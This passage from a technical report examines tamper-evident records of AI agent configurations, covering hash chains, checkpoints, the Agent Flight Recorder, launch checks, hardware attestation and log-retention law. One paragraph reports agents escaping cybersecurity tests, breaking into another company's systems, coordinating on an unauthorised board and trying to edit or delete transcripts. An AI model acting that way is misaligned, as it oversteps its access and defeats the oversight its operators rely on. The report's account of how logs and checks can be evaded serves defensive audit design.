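A proof for one record doesn't show that the rest of the log is intact. To check the rest, an auditor has to compare top digests from two dates and verify that the later log contains everything in the earlier one, in the same order. Crosby and Wallach's main contribution was an efficient way to do this.

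Suppose the auditor received a top digest at 03:00 on 3 March, when the log had six records, and another on 6 March, when it had eight. The first top digest was the hash of h1234 followed by h56. The retailer sends the auditor h1234, h56 and h78. The auditor hashes h1234 with h56 and checks the result against the first top digest. It then hashes h56 with h78, hashes h1234 with that result, and checks the final hash against the second top digest. If both match, the first six records are the same in both versions of the log, although the auditor hasn't read any of them.

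If the retailer had removed records 6 and 7 in the meantime, it could not produce three digests that pass both checks. The removal would go undetected, however, if the auditor's last digest came from 24 February. That digest would cover only records 1 to 5, which the forger left alone, so the shortened history would pass as a valid extension of them.

The largest use of this method is on the web. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Anyone can audit the logs and look for certificates that an authority should not have issued. The intention is that browsers and other software will refuse a certificate that isn't in a log, so authorities have to log everything they issue. Operators of AI agents face no comparable pressure, because a customer's browser has no reason to refuse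 a refund agent whose configuration is missing from a public log. They will publish only if a law, a contract or their own policy requires it.

### Keys that change after every entry

An intruder who breaks into the recorder's machine can take any signing key it holds and use it to forge old entries. Schneier and Kelsey propose changing the key after every entry and destroying the old one, and Bellare and Yee (2001) developed the same idea. This gives the log forward integrity, which means that an intruder who breaks in today can't falsify yesterday's entries without detection.

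On 12 January, the recorder and the auditor agree on a secret key, A_1. For each record, the recorder computes the chain link, c_i, and then a tag, which is a short value that nobody can produce without the current key. It then replaces the key:

```
tag_i   = MAC(A_i, c_i)
A_(i+1) = H("Increment Hash", A_i)
```

The MAC (message authentication code) function produces the tag. The recorder erases each key A_i as soon as it has A_(i+1). The new key doesn't reveal the old one because nobody can run a hash function backwards. The auditor kept A_1, so it can compute every later key and check every tag.

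If an intruder takes over the recorder at noon on 4 March, after record 7, the only key on the machine is A_8, so the intruder can't alter record 6, which would require A_6. The intruder could delete records 6 and 7 and leave a shortened log that looks valid, but the next entry would have to be a new record 6, and the intruder can't produce its tag. The log therefore can't grow, and the auditor will notice the next time it expects an entry.

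From record 8 onwards, the intruder can write anything. Schneier and Kelsey say no security measure can protect entries written after a break-in. An entry the recorder is still writing when the intruder arrives is also at risk, because its key may still be in memory.

Evolving keys don't restrain the operator or the auditor, since either could keep a copy of A_1 on the first day and forge the whole log later. The keys are also less necessary for configuration records than for activity logs. Schneier and Kelsey point out that the problem doesn't arise if the machine can send each entry to a safe place as soon as it writes it. A recorder that produces one entry a week can easily do that, unless the agent runs somewhere that is often offline, such as a ship.

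### When the operator is the suspect

The strongest protection against the operator is a checkpoint, a digest of the whole record at one moment, held by someone the operator doesn't control. For the refund agent, a checkpoint would contain the log's name, the time, the number of entries and the top digest, all signed by the retailer. It fits in a short message and doesn't disclose any prompts, but it does show how often the retailer changes its agent.

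The number of entries is worth including in a checkpoint because logs of different lengths can have the same top digest. When the number of entries isn't a power of two, some programs, including the one by Bindschaedler and colleagues, fill the empty places in the tree by repeating the last entry. A log of seven entries then has the same top digest as a log of eight that contains the same seven entries and repeats the last one.

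The retailer could lodge its checkpoints with any of four kinds of outsider:

| Holder | What an investigator has to trust | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | That the auditor keeps the checkpoints and doesn't collude with the retailer | The auditor's fee | Seconds |
| Timestamping authority | The authority's clock and signing key | Low | Seconds |
| Transparency log with witnesses | That the log's operator and most of the witnesses don't collude | Low if a suitable log exists | Seconds to hours, depending on the log |
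| Public blockchain | That the network keeps running and doesn't reverse old entries | From a fraction of a cent to several dollars per checkpoint | Seconds to minutes, longer for finality |

An auditor is the simplest choice. Besides storing digests, it can hold an encrypted copy of the records, ask why a checkpoint is late, and demand proof that entries have only been added to the log. But the retailer pays the auditor, so a bank in a dispute may not accept the auditor's word.

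A timestamping authority adds the time to a digest and signs the result. The signature is good evidence that the digest existed by then, but the authority will sign any digest it receives. At 03:00, the retailer could have obtained timestamps for both the full history and the shortened one, then thrown away whichever receipt proved inconvenient. A timestamp therefore does little to expose conflicting histories unless someone else keeps a complete list of the timestamped digests.

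A transparency log is such a list, stored as a Merkle tree of checkpoints from many operators. Anyone can read it, so two conflicting checkpoints from the retailer would both be visible. The company that runs the log might show different versions to different people, but witnesses make this harder. Each witness is an independent organisation that stores the log's last top digest and signs a new one only after checking that it extends the old one. To show two versions, the company would have to get enough witnesses to sign both.

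A public blockchain works similarly, except that a large network of computers agrees on the list and no single company runs it. Operators could also hold checkpoints for each other. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines record each other's latest links in their own logs, so a forger would have to alter several logs at once. The retailer and its delivery company could do this at almost no cost.

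None of these arrangements helps if the retailer refuses to hand over the records, because the outsider holds only digests. The retailer could also secretly run a second log and produce it after an incident, so it should tell the outsider from the start which log belongs to which agent.

### The hour between checkpoints

A checkpoint protects only the entries that exist when the operator sends it. Suppose the retailer sends one every hour. The checkpoint at 02:00 on 3 March covers records 1 to 5. Record 6 is added at 02:10, and the next checkpoint is sent at 03:00. For those 50 minutes, anyone who controls the store can delete record 6 or add a false approval to it, and no outsider will have a digest that reveals the change.

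Someone could commit fraud within that hour by raising the limit at 02:10, having the agent pay several large refunds, restoring the limit at 02:50 and deleting the records of both changes. The 03:00 checkpoint would cover the same five records as the previous one, and every later check would pass.

Fifty minutes is also a long time for an agent. Brömme refers to a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from internal cybersecurity tests and broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and documented attempts to spoof, edit or delete the transcripts. An outside checkpoint would have limited the agents' ability to rewrite messages it already covered, though it could not have stopped them from communicating.

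Brömme proposes sending checkpoints for important events immediately and grouping those for routine events. Every configuration change counts as important, and there are few of them, so the recorder should send a checkpoint as soon as it writes an entry. This reduces the gap from an hour to a few seconds. The retailer would have sent eight checkpoints in under two months.

The hourly checkpoints are worth keeping even when nothing has changed, because an auditor who expects one every hour will notice if the recorder stops working or the number of entries falls.

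A checkpoint proves only that a record existed by the time of the checkpoint, as Brömme notes, so the retailer could prepare an entry days in advance. The auditor can also set an earliest time by answering each checkpoint with a random number, which the recorder copies into the next entry. If record 6 contains the number that the auditor sent at 02:00, and the 03:00 checkpoint covers record 6, someone wrote it between those times.

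### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues combined most of these methods in the Agent Flight Recorder, a prototype of about 1,500 lines of Python. It records an agent's actions, not its configuration, but the way it protects entries would also work for configuration records. Each entry has eight parts: the action the model proposed, the guardrails' verdicts, any human approval, the command that actually ran, its effects, the sources the agent had read, the versions of its software, and any other agent that had delegated the task.

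The recorder links the entries in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree for each group of 100. It then joins each tree's top digest, M_t, to the result for the previous group:

`R_t = H(M_t || R_(t-1))`

Only the 32-byte value R_t and a pointer to the previous value go to a public blockchain. If someone deletes a whole group, the next pointer won't match any group that remains.

Most of the tests used artificial workloads of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tool calls, about 15% of which ran at the same time as others. Bindschaedler and colleagues also replayed 38 events from five real sessions of SWE-agent, a coding agent, and sent 100 checkpoints to a test blockchain. The recorder takes 48 microseconds per event, compared with about 20 for plain logging, and uses 512 bytes per entry, compared with 272. One event in a hundred closes a group and takes about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder has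 to sign a blockchain transaction. An operator could run the signing in the background.

The tampering test made changes at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. In this test, a fork was a second history with the same beginning as the original. The table shows how often each set of protections revealed the change.

| Tampering | Hash chain only | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, trees and blockchain |
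|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Forking the history | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The chain missed the edit and the deletion at the end of the log, where no later entry depends on the changed one.

The first two columns probably overstate the protection. The simulated attacker evidently didn't recompute the later links, since a recomputed chain would have passed the check. An attacker who controlled the store could also rebuild the trees. Only the right-hand column is a useful measure of protection against that attacker, because the blockchain holds digests that the attacker can't replace.

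The structured entries also made searching easier. When Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for a particular guardrail check, a text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct. Searching the structured entries by field returned only the correct one. The researchers chose the questions and the simulated incidents themselves, so investigators of real incidents may see a smaller difference.

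Sending checkpoints for 100,000 events, in groups of 100, would cost $6,885 on the Ethereum blockchain, or $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. These figures combine measured computing work with assumed prices, including $2,500 per ether. Smaller groups cost more but leave less time to rewrite records before the next checkpoint. At one event per second, groups of ten would cut that time to ten seconds and raise the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95.

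Sending a checkpoint after a set number of events doesn't suit configuration records. At the rate of its first eight records, the retailer would take almost two years to fill a group of 100, and until then every record in the group could be rewritten. It would have to send checkpoints at set times or after each change. At the same prices, hourly checkpoints would cost about $20 a year on the cheaper network and about $60,000 on Ethereum itself.

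Bindschaedler and colleagues list six limits. The recorder can't protect events that never reach it, guarantee that anything written after an attacker takes over the machine is genuine, or restore full entries that the operator loses. It captures tool calls, but not the model's inner workings or messages that agents exchange by other routes. When the blockchain is unavailable, the agent keeps running without checkpoints. An operator may also deliberately delay a checkpoint while it edits the log, and nobody will notice unless someone is monitoring the schedule.

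### Whether a blockchain is necessary

The argument for a blockchain is that the parties to a dispute don't have to agree in advance on whom to trust. Bindschaedler and colleagues compared blockchains with signed digests, timestamping authorities and transparency logs, and found that each of these alternatives requires such an agreement. For example, the retailer's refund agent might accept a claim from the shopping agent of a company with which the retailer has no contract and no common auditor. If the two companies later disagree about who authorised the refund, both can read the same blockchain.

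This advantage is smaller than it sounds, because the companies must still settle two other matters, and if they can do that, they could probably agree on an auditor too. First, the bank has to know which blockchain address belongs to the retailer's recorder. Otherwise, the retailer could post two histories from two addresses and reveal only one. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore want operators to publish the address beforehand. Second, the parties need a separate arrangement for storing and disclosing the full entries.

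The blockchain was also the only kind of outside checkpoint tested, so the results don't show that it works better than the alternatives. Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that a hash chain in write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler for companies with an agreed auditor. Brömme also builds on a blockchain but accepts that other outside records could serve the same purpose. Brömme's paper describes an architecture but does not test its performance or security.

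The order of entries on a blockchain can also be misleading. Brömme warns that when several agents submit checkpoints at once, the order may depend on the fees they paid or on network delays. The recorder therefore still has to number its own entries.

Ethereum also calls for caution because its users sign transactions with a 256-bit elliptic curve, and Valsorda suspects a weakness in curves of that size. If the weakness exists, someone might be able to post false checkpoints in the retailer's name. Many timestamping authorities' signatures could have a similar problem. An auditor that has recorded the digests in its own files doesn't need a signature to know what it received.

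A sensible arrangement for the retailer is to keep the record under a compliance-mode lock in a separate account, store an encrypted copy with its auditor, and send the auditor a checkpoint every hour and after every change. If the retailer expects to deal with people who don't trust the auditor, it can also send the checkpoints to a transparency log or a blockchain without altering the record. It has to start sending checkpoints before a dispute arises, because a checkpoint sent in May can't show what the record contained in March.

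## Showing that the recorded configuration is the one that ran

A locked store and an auditor's checkpoints protect whatever the recorder writes, even if it is wrong. If the recorder had copied the refund limit from an old file on 3 March, record 6 would list $200, every digest would match, and the auditor would hold a checkpoint for a configuration that the agent never used.

Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, describes the same weakness in signed logs of agents' actions. If someone swaps the model or disables a safety filter, the agent's software can keep signing well-formed entries that describe the old setup, because the software that signs the log is also the software the log is meant to check. A valid signature identifies the signer, but, as *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out, it doesn't show that the claims are true or that the signer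 included every relevant fact.

### False, missing and late entries

A **false entry** describes a configuration that wasn't in force. In *AIVS*, a proposed format for session logs, Stone (2026) concedes that a valid hash chain can contain invented actions. Investigators can expose a false entry only by comparing it with evidence from another source, such as the text that reached the model.

A **missing entry** is harder to find because there is nothing to compare. Numbering the records can show that someone removed one, but not that the recorder never wrote one. The Agent Flight Recorder's guarantees therefore exclude events that don't reach it. Detecting those omissions requires someone else to keep a separate count of what should be in the record.

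A **late entry** may be true. Suppose the retailer had written record 6 at 11:00, after a colleague noticed the sofa refund, and entered 02:10 as the time the change took effect. The only evidence for 02:10 would be somebody's word. A checkpoint made at 03:00 that covers the record rules out the possibility that it was written later.

### Four places to capture the configuration

The recorder can get its information from four places.

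| Source | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Its own account of its instructions and tools | Anything it misreports or leaves out |
| The deployment pipeline | Each change that passes through it, with the author and approval | Changes by another route, and text that software adds later |
| A gateway between the agent and the model | The exact request, including the resolved prompt, tool descriptions and settings | Who made a change, requests that bypass the gateway, and anything the provider does afterwards |
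| The provider | The request as it arrived, the exact model, and any instructions the provider added | The operator's reasons and approvals, and guardrails on the operator's side |

The agent is the weakest source of evidence for which configuration ran. In *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) accept that an agent that records itself can produce useful data, but they say its record would not hold up if one of the parties denied what it shows. They want tools and services to record each request as it arrives, not as the agent reports it.

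The pipeline would have missed record 6, because d.moreau raised the limit from an administrator's console. A gateway would have caught the change, though not necessarily at 02:10, because it handles a prompt only when the refund service sends one. If no customer wrote until 06:00, the new prompt would not have reached the gateway until then, and nothing in the request would have identified d.moreau.

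The retailer therefore needs both. The pipeline and the console's login system supply the author and the approval, and the gateway supplies the text. If a prompt passes through the gateway and no change record matches it, someone has changed the agent by another route. The recorder should then write an entry that lists the author as "unknown" and alert the security team.

All of this assumes that every request passes through the gateway. The retailer can make that likely by giving the provider's key only to the gateway. It can also compare the number of requests in its log with the number on the provider's bill. A higher number on the bill would mean some requests had bypassed the gateway.

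### Recording before the agent acts

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) describes a draft format for agents' activity logs, now at version 01, dated August 2026. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, hosts the draft, but Sharif submitted it as an individual, so it doesn't carry the IETF's endorsement.

The draft grades agents from L0 to L4 by how thoroughly others can verify their identity. At L0 and L1, an agent may write its own log, and the first entry should declare this. From L2 up, the draft recommends but does not require that a separate component, such as a gateway, write the log and sign it with its own key. Sharif reasons that an independent recorder has no incentive to omit or alter anything. That is fair if the gateway's operator has no stake in the agent's task, but here the retailer owns the gateway and has a stake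 if a bank disputes a refund.

The first entry of each session should also contain a digest of the agent's configuration and a list of its tools. The draft doesn't specify which settings the digest covers. The manifest digest is the obvious choice, because it ties the activity log to one configuration record. The draft has a separate entry type for configuration changes that happen during a session.

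Version 01 added a rule that each entry must state whether the recorder wrote it before, during or after the action, because an entry written after a payment can't show that anyone checked the payment beforehand. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, it also added a rule that an entry must come before any action that moves money. In the draft's example, a payment agent transfers £500, and the entry approving the transfer is dated 10 milliseconds before the transfer.

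The weak point is that the recorder fills in the "before" label. The draft forbids false labels, but an outsider can't detect one from the entry. A timestamp from an outside authority would help, but it would add 50 to 200 milliseconds per entry. For the sofa refund, the retailer could instead show that its auditor received a checkpoint covering the approval before the card company received the payment.

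### Digests taken when the context is assembled

A model's context is everything it receives for one step: the system prompt, rule files, tool descriptions, saved notes and the conversation so far. The surrounding software assembles the context anew for each step, and that is the operator's last chance to record what the model will receive.

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose taking digests of the rule files, tool descriptions and recalled memories at that moment. The surrounding software writes the entry because the model may misreport what it read. The entry goes to a store the agent can't modify. In their tests, this step typically took 12.5 microseconds and produced an entry of about 500 bytes.

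They also record seven other kinds of transfer, such as when the software shortens a long conversation or writes to memory. In 240 test runs, half of them with deliberately introduced faults, the full set of entries revealed 98.3% of the violations, compared with 16.7% for a log of tool calls alone. Shah and Kathrotia chose the faults and designed the entries, so the gap may be narrower in ordinary use, but it makes sense that a log of tool calls wouldn't show that a rule had disappeared from the context three steps earlier.

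Even an exact copy of the request can be an incomplete record. To save work, the server that runs a model may keep intermediate results from earlier text, and some may remain after the agent cancels a step. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which these remaining results changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the cancelled text was no longer in the request. If a provider hides this stored state, Shah and Kathrotia have the software flag the gap in its entry.

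Their design assumes that the surrounding software is honest and that the operator can't rewrite the store. It also leaves open what happens if the agent finds a channel that nobody logs. A digest of a rule file shows only that the model received the rule. In another study they cite, 84% to 96% of the security rules in such files had no matching control in the software. The retailer's $200 limit also had none until record 8.

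### Starting the agent only on a recorded configuration

The operator can make missing entries much rarer by refusing to run an agent whose configuration isn't in the store. For the refund agent, the rule could work like this:

1. The recorder writes the new configuration to the store, with its manifest digest, before anyone puts it into use.
2. A launcher, which is a small program that the agent can't alter, collects the prompt, tools, guardrails and other parts that the agent is about to use. It computes the manifest digest from them.
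3. The launcher compares that digest with the one in the latest record for this deployment.
4. If they match, the launcher releases the payment credential and opens the gateway to the agent. If they don't, it does neither and sends an alert.
5. From then on, the gateway adds the record's number and manifest digest to its entry for every request.

The third step has to use the latest record. K6, the digest of the configuration with the $2,000 limit, stays in the store permanently. If the launcher accepted any recorded digest, someone could restore that limit in April without adding a new record.

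The gateway's entry for the sofa refund would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 March 2026, 09:30:04 |
| Configuration record | 6 |
| Manifest digest | K6 |
| Resolved prompt digest | R3 |
| Model requested and reported | larch-2-2026-01-20 |
| Provider's request number | 58113 |

An investigator can now go straight from the refund to the configuration behind it, without inferring it from the times. They can also list every other request that cites record 6 to quickly find the other customers affected.

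The rule wouldn't have stopped d.moreau, because the edit would have produced record 6 and the agent would have started from that record. To block unapproved changes, the launcher would also have to check for an approval or a waiver, and change 6 had neither.

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, tested a check of this kind on simulated agents that handled student records. Before the model ran, the software compared the model, one tool and a digest of the system prompt with approved values, and stopped if any differed. Without any defences, attacks that replaced the prompt failed 27% of the time, because the model refused to follow the new prompt. Attacks that swapped the model always succeeded, because the substitute did the task it was given. With the check, both kinds of attack always failed.

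The gaps in the test are more informative than the perfect scores, because comparing digests will always detect one that differs. The check ran only once, when a request first arrived, so agents that the request reached later went unchecked. The software identified the tool by its module and function name, so an edit inside the function would presumably have passed. Nguyen and Husain also released a version for real use, which can't detect false reports from a compromised machine.

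The retailer has a similar gap if its refund service rereads the prompt for each request. An edit from the console then takes effect without a restart, so the launcher never runs. To close this gap, the gateway could insert the system prompt itself, using the template from the latest record. The refund service would send only the date and the conversation, and edits made outside the record would have no effect.

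### Whether the agent should stop when the store is down

If the agent stops whenever the store is unavailable, anyone who can disable the store can halt refunds. If it keeps running as usual, an employee can disable the store and then raise the limit unseen.

A reasonable compromise is to let the agent continue on its current configuration while the store is unavailable, but not to accept a new one. The store could issue a signed confirmation that expires after an hour, and the gateway would accept requests until then. The gateway would save its entries locally and send them once the store is back. It could allow small refunds and hold larger ones. An emergency stop or a cut in the agent's limits could still take effect at once and be recorded afterwards.

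Sharif's rule for high-risk systems is stricter. No money may move without an earlier log entry, so payments have to stop if the log can't accept entries. A refund agent probably isn't high-risk under the AI Act, but the rule suits any payment the retailer couldn't recover.

The outage itself belongs in the record. Sharif requires an entry to document any gap left by a crash.

### Comparing live settings with the record

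Settings can drift from the record after a start-up check. To catch this, a separate program with read-only access can collect the live settings every few minutes, build a manifest from them and compare it with the latest record. If only the guardrails differ, someone has probably switched one off.

The program should get each setting from the system that enforces it. The retailer's file may list a payment limit of $2,500 for credential 118, but the payment system controls what that credential can do, so the program should query the payment system. Sharif recommends comparing two copies of the record hourly or daily. This is a good way to find tampering or lost entries, but it can't replace querying the enforcing system, because if the recorder wrote a false entry, both copies will contain it.

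A change that someone makes and reverses between two comparisons can still go undetected. Irregular timing makes such a change riskier to attempt, but only a check on every request ensures that it is detected.

### What published prompts prove

In July 2025, Grok began praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". Its prompts had been public since the incident in May, so outsiders could examine them. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI had added an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Czopek (2025) noted in the PolitiFact article *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that the offensive posts came after that change.

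Late on 11 July, xAI instead blamed the upstream code update that had restored discarded instructions. The update had gone live at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, according to the statement quoted by Engadget. iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI as calling the cause "independent of the underlying language model". One of the instructions xAI blamed told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which led it to echo hateful threads.

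Willison found that the first of those lines was missing from the published history. xAI updated that history by hand, and he suggested publishing each prompt automatically when the company deployed it, which would prevent forgotten updates. But automatically publishing only the main prompt file would still have missed instructions that other code supplied. To include those, xAI would have had to publish the fixed instructions as sent to the model, with users' posts removed.

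The published prompts were still useful because they committed xAI to a particular text, which let Willison spot the discrepancy. But they didn't prove that Grok received only that text, and they drew attention to a line that xAI didn't blame in its explanation. That line may also have contributed, but outsiders can't tell.

### Hardware attestation

All the checks so far rely on software that the operator controls. A retailer that wanted to deceive its bank could alter the launcher and the gateway too. Hardware attestation moves part of the evidence into a chip whose signing key the operator can't read.

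It usually relies on one of two kinds of hardware. A trusted platform module (TPM) is a chip that stores measurements of the software on a machine. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor, where code runs out of reach of the rest of the machine, including its administrator. The details vary, but with a TPM the process is as follows:

1. As the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it and adds the digest to a register in the chip, in the same way as a hash chain adds an entry. The final value therefore depends on every piece and on their order.
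2. A verifier, such as the bank's auditor, sends a random number.
3. The chip signs the register's value together with the random number.
4. The verifier checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, that the value matches the one for the approved software, and that the random number is the one it sent. A wrong number means that someone may be replaying an old report.

Sokolov tried this on an emulated chip, with one register representing the model. The verifier accepted a fresh report from the approved setup. When Sokolov changed the model's digest, the signature was still valid, but the verifier rejected the report because the register value no longer matched. It also rejected an old report sent in answer to a new random number. Each report included a digest of the agent's action, so a forged action failed too. The test shows that the procedure works, but not that real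 hardware would resist an attacker. Sokolov also used a placeholder instead of measuring an actual model.

A machine can also produce such reports continuously. Sokolov cites Keylime, an existing system that keeps comparing signed measurements with approved values, which amounts to a hardware-backed drift check.

### Prompts that load after the measurement

The measurement covers only what the machine loads at start-up. If the refund service reads its prompt from a settings page after that, the report on 3 March would have been the same at 02:00 and 09:30. The bank could have confirmed that refund service 3.8.2 was running unmodified without learning anything about the $2,000.

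In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) deliberately leave the prompt unmeasured to let developers keep the rest of the agent private while proving that a guardrail ran. The protected area measures the guardrail's published code, then loads the private agent, including its prompt, as unmeasured input. For each reply, it signs a report covering the guardrail and a digest of the user's message and the reply. The system detected all 210 simulated attempts to alter the guardrail, the report or the reply.

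Running in the protected area slowed the agent by 34% on average. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, over 18 times the $0.0104 for an ordinary one but still less than $5 a day. Jin and colleagues warn against treating the result as proof of safety, because guardrails make mistakes and a developer can study the published code to get around them. The unmeasured agent might also bypass the guardrail if it can run commands inside the protected area.

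An operator that wants to prove which prompt ran can include it in the start-up measurement. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes such a system for public agencies that use a model to help score grant applications. The hardware measures the model, the scoring rules and the prompt template. The agency signs a list of the approved digests and puts it in a transparency log before scoring starts, so it can't redefine the approved setup after a complaint. Bicakci would prefer an independent body to maintain the list, since the agency has an interest in what it contains. The paper doesn't report a working version.

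The drawback is that every new prompt needs a restart and a new approved value. That would not be much of a burden for the retailer, which made eight changes in two months. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) suggests that if the agent's list of tools is fixed at the start, the measurement should include it, which would show that the agent had no other tools. The measurement would not cover what another company's tool does on that company's server.

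Alternatively, the measured software can hash each prompt as it loads and add the digest to its signed reports. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a report that ties the model, the inputs and a fixed system prompt to the output. Omega, the system in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), saves time by measuring only what is new since the last report. The retailer could also have the measured software reject any prompt whose digest isn't in the latest configuration record. An outsider could then verify that the start-up rule is enforced without having to trust the retailer.

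Attestation can't show that the retailer has only one agent. The retailer could run an attested copy for inspection and send some customers to a different one. A customer is protected only if the attestation report covers their own conversation and somebody checks it. Bicakci adds that the evidence depends on the chip's manufacturer and on the hardware having no undisclosed flaws. Attestation also doesn't show whether the prompt is flawed.

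### Changes that only the provider can see

Most operators send their requests to a model on the provider's machines, so attestation of their own machines covers nothing past the gateway. Operators can record the model name they requested, the version the provider reported, the provider's request ID, and any published notice of a change, but none of these would reveal a change that the provider didn't announce.

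Regular tests can hint that the agent isn't running the recorded configuration. The retailer checked change 5 against 60 past requests, and it could rerun them every night under the same configuration. If the agent usually approved 20 of them and suddenly approved 35, something had probably changed. But normal variation would hide small shifts, and the results wouldn't show whether the cause was a new model or new hidden instructions.

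Outsiders can better check which configuration ran if the model is open-weight. *TOPLOC* (2025) notes that a company running such a model could cut its numerical precision to save money, retrain it to favour certain views, or put an undisclosed system prompt ahead of the customer's. The paper's method stores a compact summary of the model's internal calculations, which someone else can check by running the same model on the same input. In the paper's experiments, it detected every change of model, prompt or precision. The retailer can't use this method if only the provider has the model.

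Signed statements from the provider would fill part of this gap. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a receipt for each reply that links the model's identity, digests of the input and output, and hardware attestation data. *AEX* (2026) describes statements that a provider could add to its existing service. These statements would distinguish rewriting the customer had accepted from unauthorised changes, which is useful when a request passes through a reseller.

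With a signature alone, the provider could name one model and run another. The receipt would make the lie easier to prove later, because the provider couldn't deny having made the statement. To know that the statement was true when the provider signed it, the retailer would also need evidence from the hardware. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider could supply it. The provider publishes the program that runs the model, the hardware measures that program, and the program checks that a given model name always refers to files with the same digest. The model itself can stay secret. If OpenAI had run GPT-4o this way in April 2025, the check would have failed if the company had changed the model's files but kept the name.

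Providers could also have the program report any instructions they add to a customer's prompt, since a digest of the model's files doesn't cover those. Until its provider offers such receipts, the retailer can ask for a contract requiring notice of every change to the model or its hidden instructions.

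## How long to keep the record, and what must be erased

A store that nobody can edit also keeps data the operator has a duty to erase. Suppose the retailer lets its refund agent keep notes between sessions, and on 10 March 2026 the agent writes, "Ines Keller is recovering from surgery, so give her longer to return the armchair." Later sessions will load the note, so the recorder copies it into the record store, under a lock that nobody can remove before 2033. In April, Keller, who lives in Germany, asks the retailer to erase everything it holds about her. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives her that right unless the retailer has a legal ground to refuse, and a storage setting the retailer chose itself is not a legal ground.

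Other laws set minimum periods for keeping records, and an investigation may require the retailer to stop deleting them altogether. Separately, the system prompt may contain trade secrets that the retailer wants to keep for years but show to very few people.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's record-keeping duties cover "high-risk" systems. The refund agent probably isn't one, but a second agent that decided which customers may buy furniture on credit probably would be. The Act defines a "provider" as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. The retailer would be the credit agent's provider, even though another company supplies the model, and also its "deployer", the organisation that uses the system.

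These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit decisions, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws.

From then on, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logging rule, which the European Commission's *Article 12* reproduces, requires logs that help people identify risks and "substantial modification" of the system, and monitor it in use. The rule lists minimum contents, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification. It doesn't mention system prompts, but a log that can't show that a prompt was rewritten would be a poor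 way to identify a modification.

RGPD's *Article 19* and the European Commission's *Article 26* require the provider and the deployer under the Act to keep the logs they control for at least six months. For an event on 3 March, that minimum ends on 3 September, too early to cover a complaint made a year later. Other laws may set a different period, and both articles specifically mention data protection law.

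The Act requires much longer retention for technical documentation, which the provider must keep available to authorities for ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18*. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 11 Technical Documentation* says the provider must write it before the system goes into service and keep it up to date. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the contents, which include the system's version and its relation to earlier ones, the versions of relevant software, dated and signed test reports, and a description of "relevant changes" over the system's lifecycle.

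That last item is the closest the Act comes to requiring a configuration history. Multiplying a spending limit by ten is surely a relevant change. But the annex requires only a description, which could be as misleading as any other summary, and doesn't require a record of who made the change. The ten years also run from the day the system went into service, so the retailer could discard the description of a change made in year nine after a year. A better rule for configuration records would start the retention period when the configuration goes out of use. Otherwise, the record of a long-lived configuration might expire while the agent is still running on it.

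Whether the Act applies at all may also depend on the change history. Under the 2026 amendments, a high-risk system already in service when the rules start is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If the retailer launches its credit agent in mid-2027, it will have an incentive to describe every later change as minor. A regulator could check those descriptions only against a record that began before the rules started.

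A planned international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, may supply the detail that the logging rule lacks. It was still a draft in 2025, so operators should check its status before writing it into a contract. Even once it is final, companies that follow it would be legally presumed to comply with the Act only if the EU adopts it as a European standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal.

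### Brokers and drug makers

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has dealt with the same problem for stockbrokers. Its Rule 17a-4 sets how long they must keep business records, typically three or six years. For decades, brokers that kept these records electronically had to use write-once storage. Since 2023, they may instead use an ordinary system with a complete, time-stamped audit trail. The trail must show every change and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it. It must also allow the broker to recreate the original record. A broker that destroyed a record's only decryption key before the period ended would break this rule, because nobody could recover the text.

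The rule covers communications about the broker's business, including internal ones, so an agent's messages to customers are clearly included. It doesn't mention system prompts, and whether a standing instruction to software counts as an internal communication is open to interpretation, so a cautious broker would keep them.

FINRA, which supervises US brokers, warned in its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, that an AI agent's multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace. It suggested that firms store logs of prompts and outputs and track which model version they used and when, but it did not introduce new rules.

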